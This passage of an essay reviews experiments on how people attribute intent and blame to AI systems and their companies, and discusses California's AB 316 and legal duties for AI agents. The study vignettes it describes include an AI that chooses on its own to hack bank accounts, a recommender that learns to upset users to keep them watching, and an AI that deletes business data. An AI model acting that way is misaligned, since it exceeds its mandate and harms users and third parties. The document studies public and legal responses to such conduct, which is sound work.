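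The chairman has the same aim and the same foresight in both versions, so neither can explain why people judge the two versions differently. Under the causal test proposed by Ward and colleagues, he intends neither side effect. Under Ashton's definition of oblique intent, he intends both if he is almost certain they will follow. Ordinary judgments match neither account, because both accounts treat the two side effects alike.

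This complicates the worry about blame, because judging an effect to be bad can also lead people to call it intentional. If a recommender distresses its users, a juror might call that effect intentional partly because distress is bad, and then treat the intention as a further reason for blame. A court could reduce the problem by asking what the recommender was trying to achieve instead of whether it upset people "intentionally". Someone can think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without thinking he was aiming to harm it.

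Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, looked for the same effect with a human, a humanoid robot and an android, which looks more like a person. They found it for the human and the android but not the humanoid robot. Existing explanations of the effect did not account for the android result. If appearance matters, that is another reason to distrust first impressions, since a lifelike face is not evidence of why a machine acted.

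### Does blaming the machine reduce blame of people?

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, used the potato farm scenario again to test whether people shift blame from the company to its robot. In every version, the robot was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. The simplest robot had no concept of pollution or human health. A second robot had both concepts and could reason about what people think and feel. A third also had something like emotions.

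The 347 participants rated the simplest robot much less reckless and less blameworthy than the other two, which they rated about the same. In this study, attributions of a guilty mind and blame rose together. The robot's sophistication accounted for 35% of the otherwise unexplained variation in recklessness ratings and 13% in blame ratings.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people also blame the company less when its robot is more sophisticated. Their evidence for this is weak. Sophistication accounted for less than 2% of the variation in blame of the company, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The result could also arise because a company that puts a crude robot in charge of a dangerous job has been more careless than one that uses a better robot, and so may deserve more blame.

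More recent experiments measure how much people blame each of several parties. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to hack, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose hacking itself, the average ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

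The user had also done something less wrong, which may explain some of the apparent transfer of blame. A later study in the series is more informative because the user's request stayed the same. When the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame of the user fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. The comparison is imperfect because it uses two groups recruited for different studies, and the second group was older on average (45 against 38).

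In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests. Ratings of the user fell again, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. So adding the developer seems to have drawn blame away from the user but not from the AI.

In a version with the roles swapped, an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. People can therefore think a machine chose to do wrong and still blame it less than a person.

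Other research points towards some transfer of blame. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that seeing an AI as having a mind led people to blame the AI more and hold the human less accountable. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared human drivers and soldiers with people who left the same tasks to autonomous machines. Participants put less blame on the people who used machines, and shifted blame to other entities as the human became less involved. Some of that shift is reasonable, since a passenger has less control than a driver.

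### When jurors cannot blame the AI

A court could try to keep blame from shifting to an AI system by telling jurors that the system cannot be at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this instruction in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

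About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One of them gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data, and wrote "I also wouldn't put separate blame on Z Inc.", the company that had deployed it. Critics of talk about machine intent fear this outcome. But another participant assigned the AI less fault because "it is up to the deployer to teach it".

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had started with identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript made different changes:

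| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up the other shares in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

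In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user when the AI was removed. In 26 of the 95 judgments where the researchers could make the comparison, the victim and user together received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them. Removing the AI from the verdict therefore does not guarantee that its maker or deployer takes the blame.

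The experiment had no group that never had the option of blaming the AI when dividing the fault. Such a group would show whether that option lowers the company's share in the first place. The cases also involved no intentional harm. Blame of the AI was only weakly correlated with participants' belief that the AI systems they use can plan or feel (rank correlations of 0.12 and 0.11), so many people seem ready to blame an AI without thinking that it has much of a mind.

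### Treating harm as an accident

None of these experiments directly tests whether denying machine intent lets companies escape blame, but the indirect evidence is mildly reassuring. Kneer and Stuart's participants blamed the company slightly more, if anything, when its robot was too simple to seem reckless. In Carro and Lagnado's studies, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm whether it had ignored its security tests or never run them.

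However, the participants knew what the developer had done wrong. In real cases, someone has to find out, and calling the harm a glitch may discourage them from looking. Killoran and Park argue that the public's tendency to blame AI can help if institutions treat it as a clue. For example, complaints that "the system wouldn't let me do otherwise" suggest that a company has given its software too much control over its staff. They want investigators to use such complaints without accepting that the machine is responsible, because they hold that AI systems lack the capacity for intention that responsibility requires.

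A better experiment would keep the harm and the company's conduct the same and change only the explanation. Researchers could tell one group that a recommender had malfunctioned, and another that it had learned to upset people because this kept them watching. They could then measure how much people in each group blamed the company and whether they wanted an investigation. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only a limited concern that blame can move away from users, and does little to show whether the word "intended" causes the movement.

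### California's AB 316

Legislators can also stop companies from using a machine's autonomy as an excuse. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. Under this law, the owner of the recommender could not escape liability by proving that the system had invented its own method.

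The law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The owner could argue that nobody could have predicted that the recommender would learn to frighten people. The owner might support this argument with much of the same evidence as the forbidden one, and courts will have to distinguish between the two.

AB 316 also does not attribute the system's intent to the company. If a claim requires intent, as fraud usually does, the victim still has to show whose intent counts.

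Defendants can also still argue that someone else was partly at fault, and the results from Nguyen and colleagues bear on that argument. Suppose the manuscript's owner lost $100,000. If the company took the AI's whole share, the owner could recover $90,000 in total, including $55,000 from the company. Under the third participant's answer, if each defendant pays only for its own share, the total falls to $75,000 and the company's part to $30,000.

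Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full $75,000 from the company if the user had no money. The victim would still not recover the $15,000 lost because the participant blamed the victim more. EU law goes further in another way by making producers of AI products released from 9 December 2026 liable for defects without proof of negligence.

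### Legal duties for AI agents

O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without personhood. They also propose that developers design the agents to refuse illegal orders from their principals, as public officials should, especially in high-stakes settings such as government.

The proposal does not depend on showing that an agent is conscious, only that it can reason about the law and act accordingly.

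To avoid offences defined by purpose, however, the agent would need some account of its own purposes. To obey the ban on spoofing, a trading agent has to determine whether it would be placing an order with the intent to cancel it. Its developer needs a definition of intent to test whether the agent gets this right. A definition like Ashton's could serve both without implying that the agent deserves punishment.

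Giving AI agents duties might make them easier to blame, since a company could say that its agent had broken the law against its wishes. But under the usual rule for employers, an employee's share of the fault is added to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and because the total of 64% exceeded a 60% threshold, the employer was liable for the full damages. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a juror who put more blame on the agent would increase what the victim could recover from the company.
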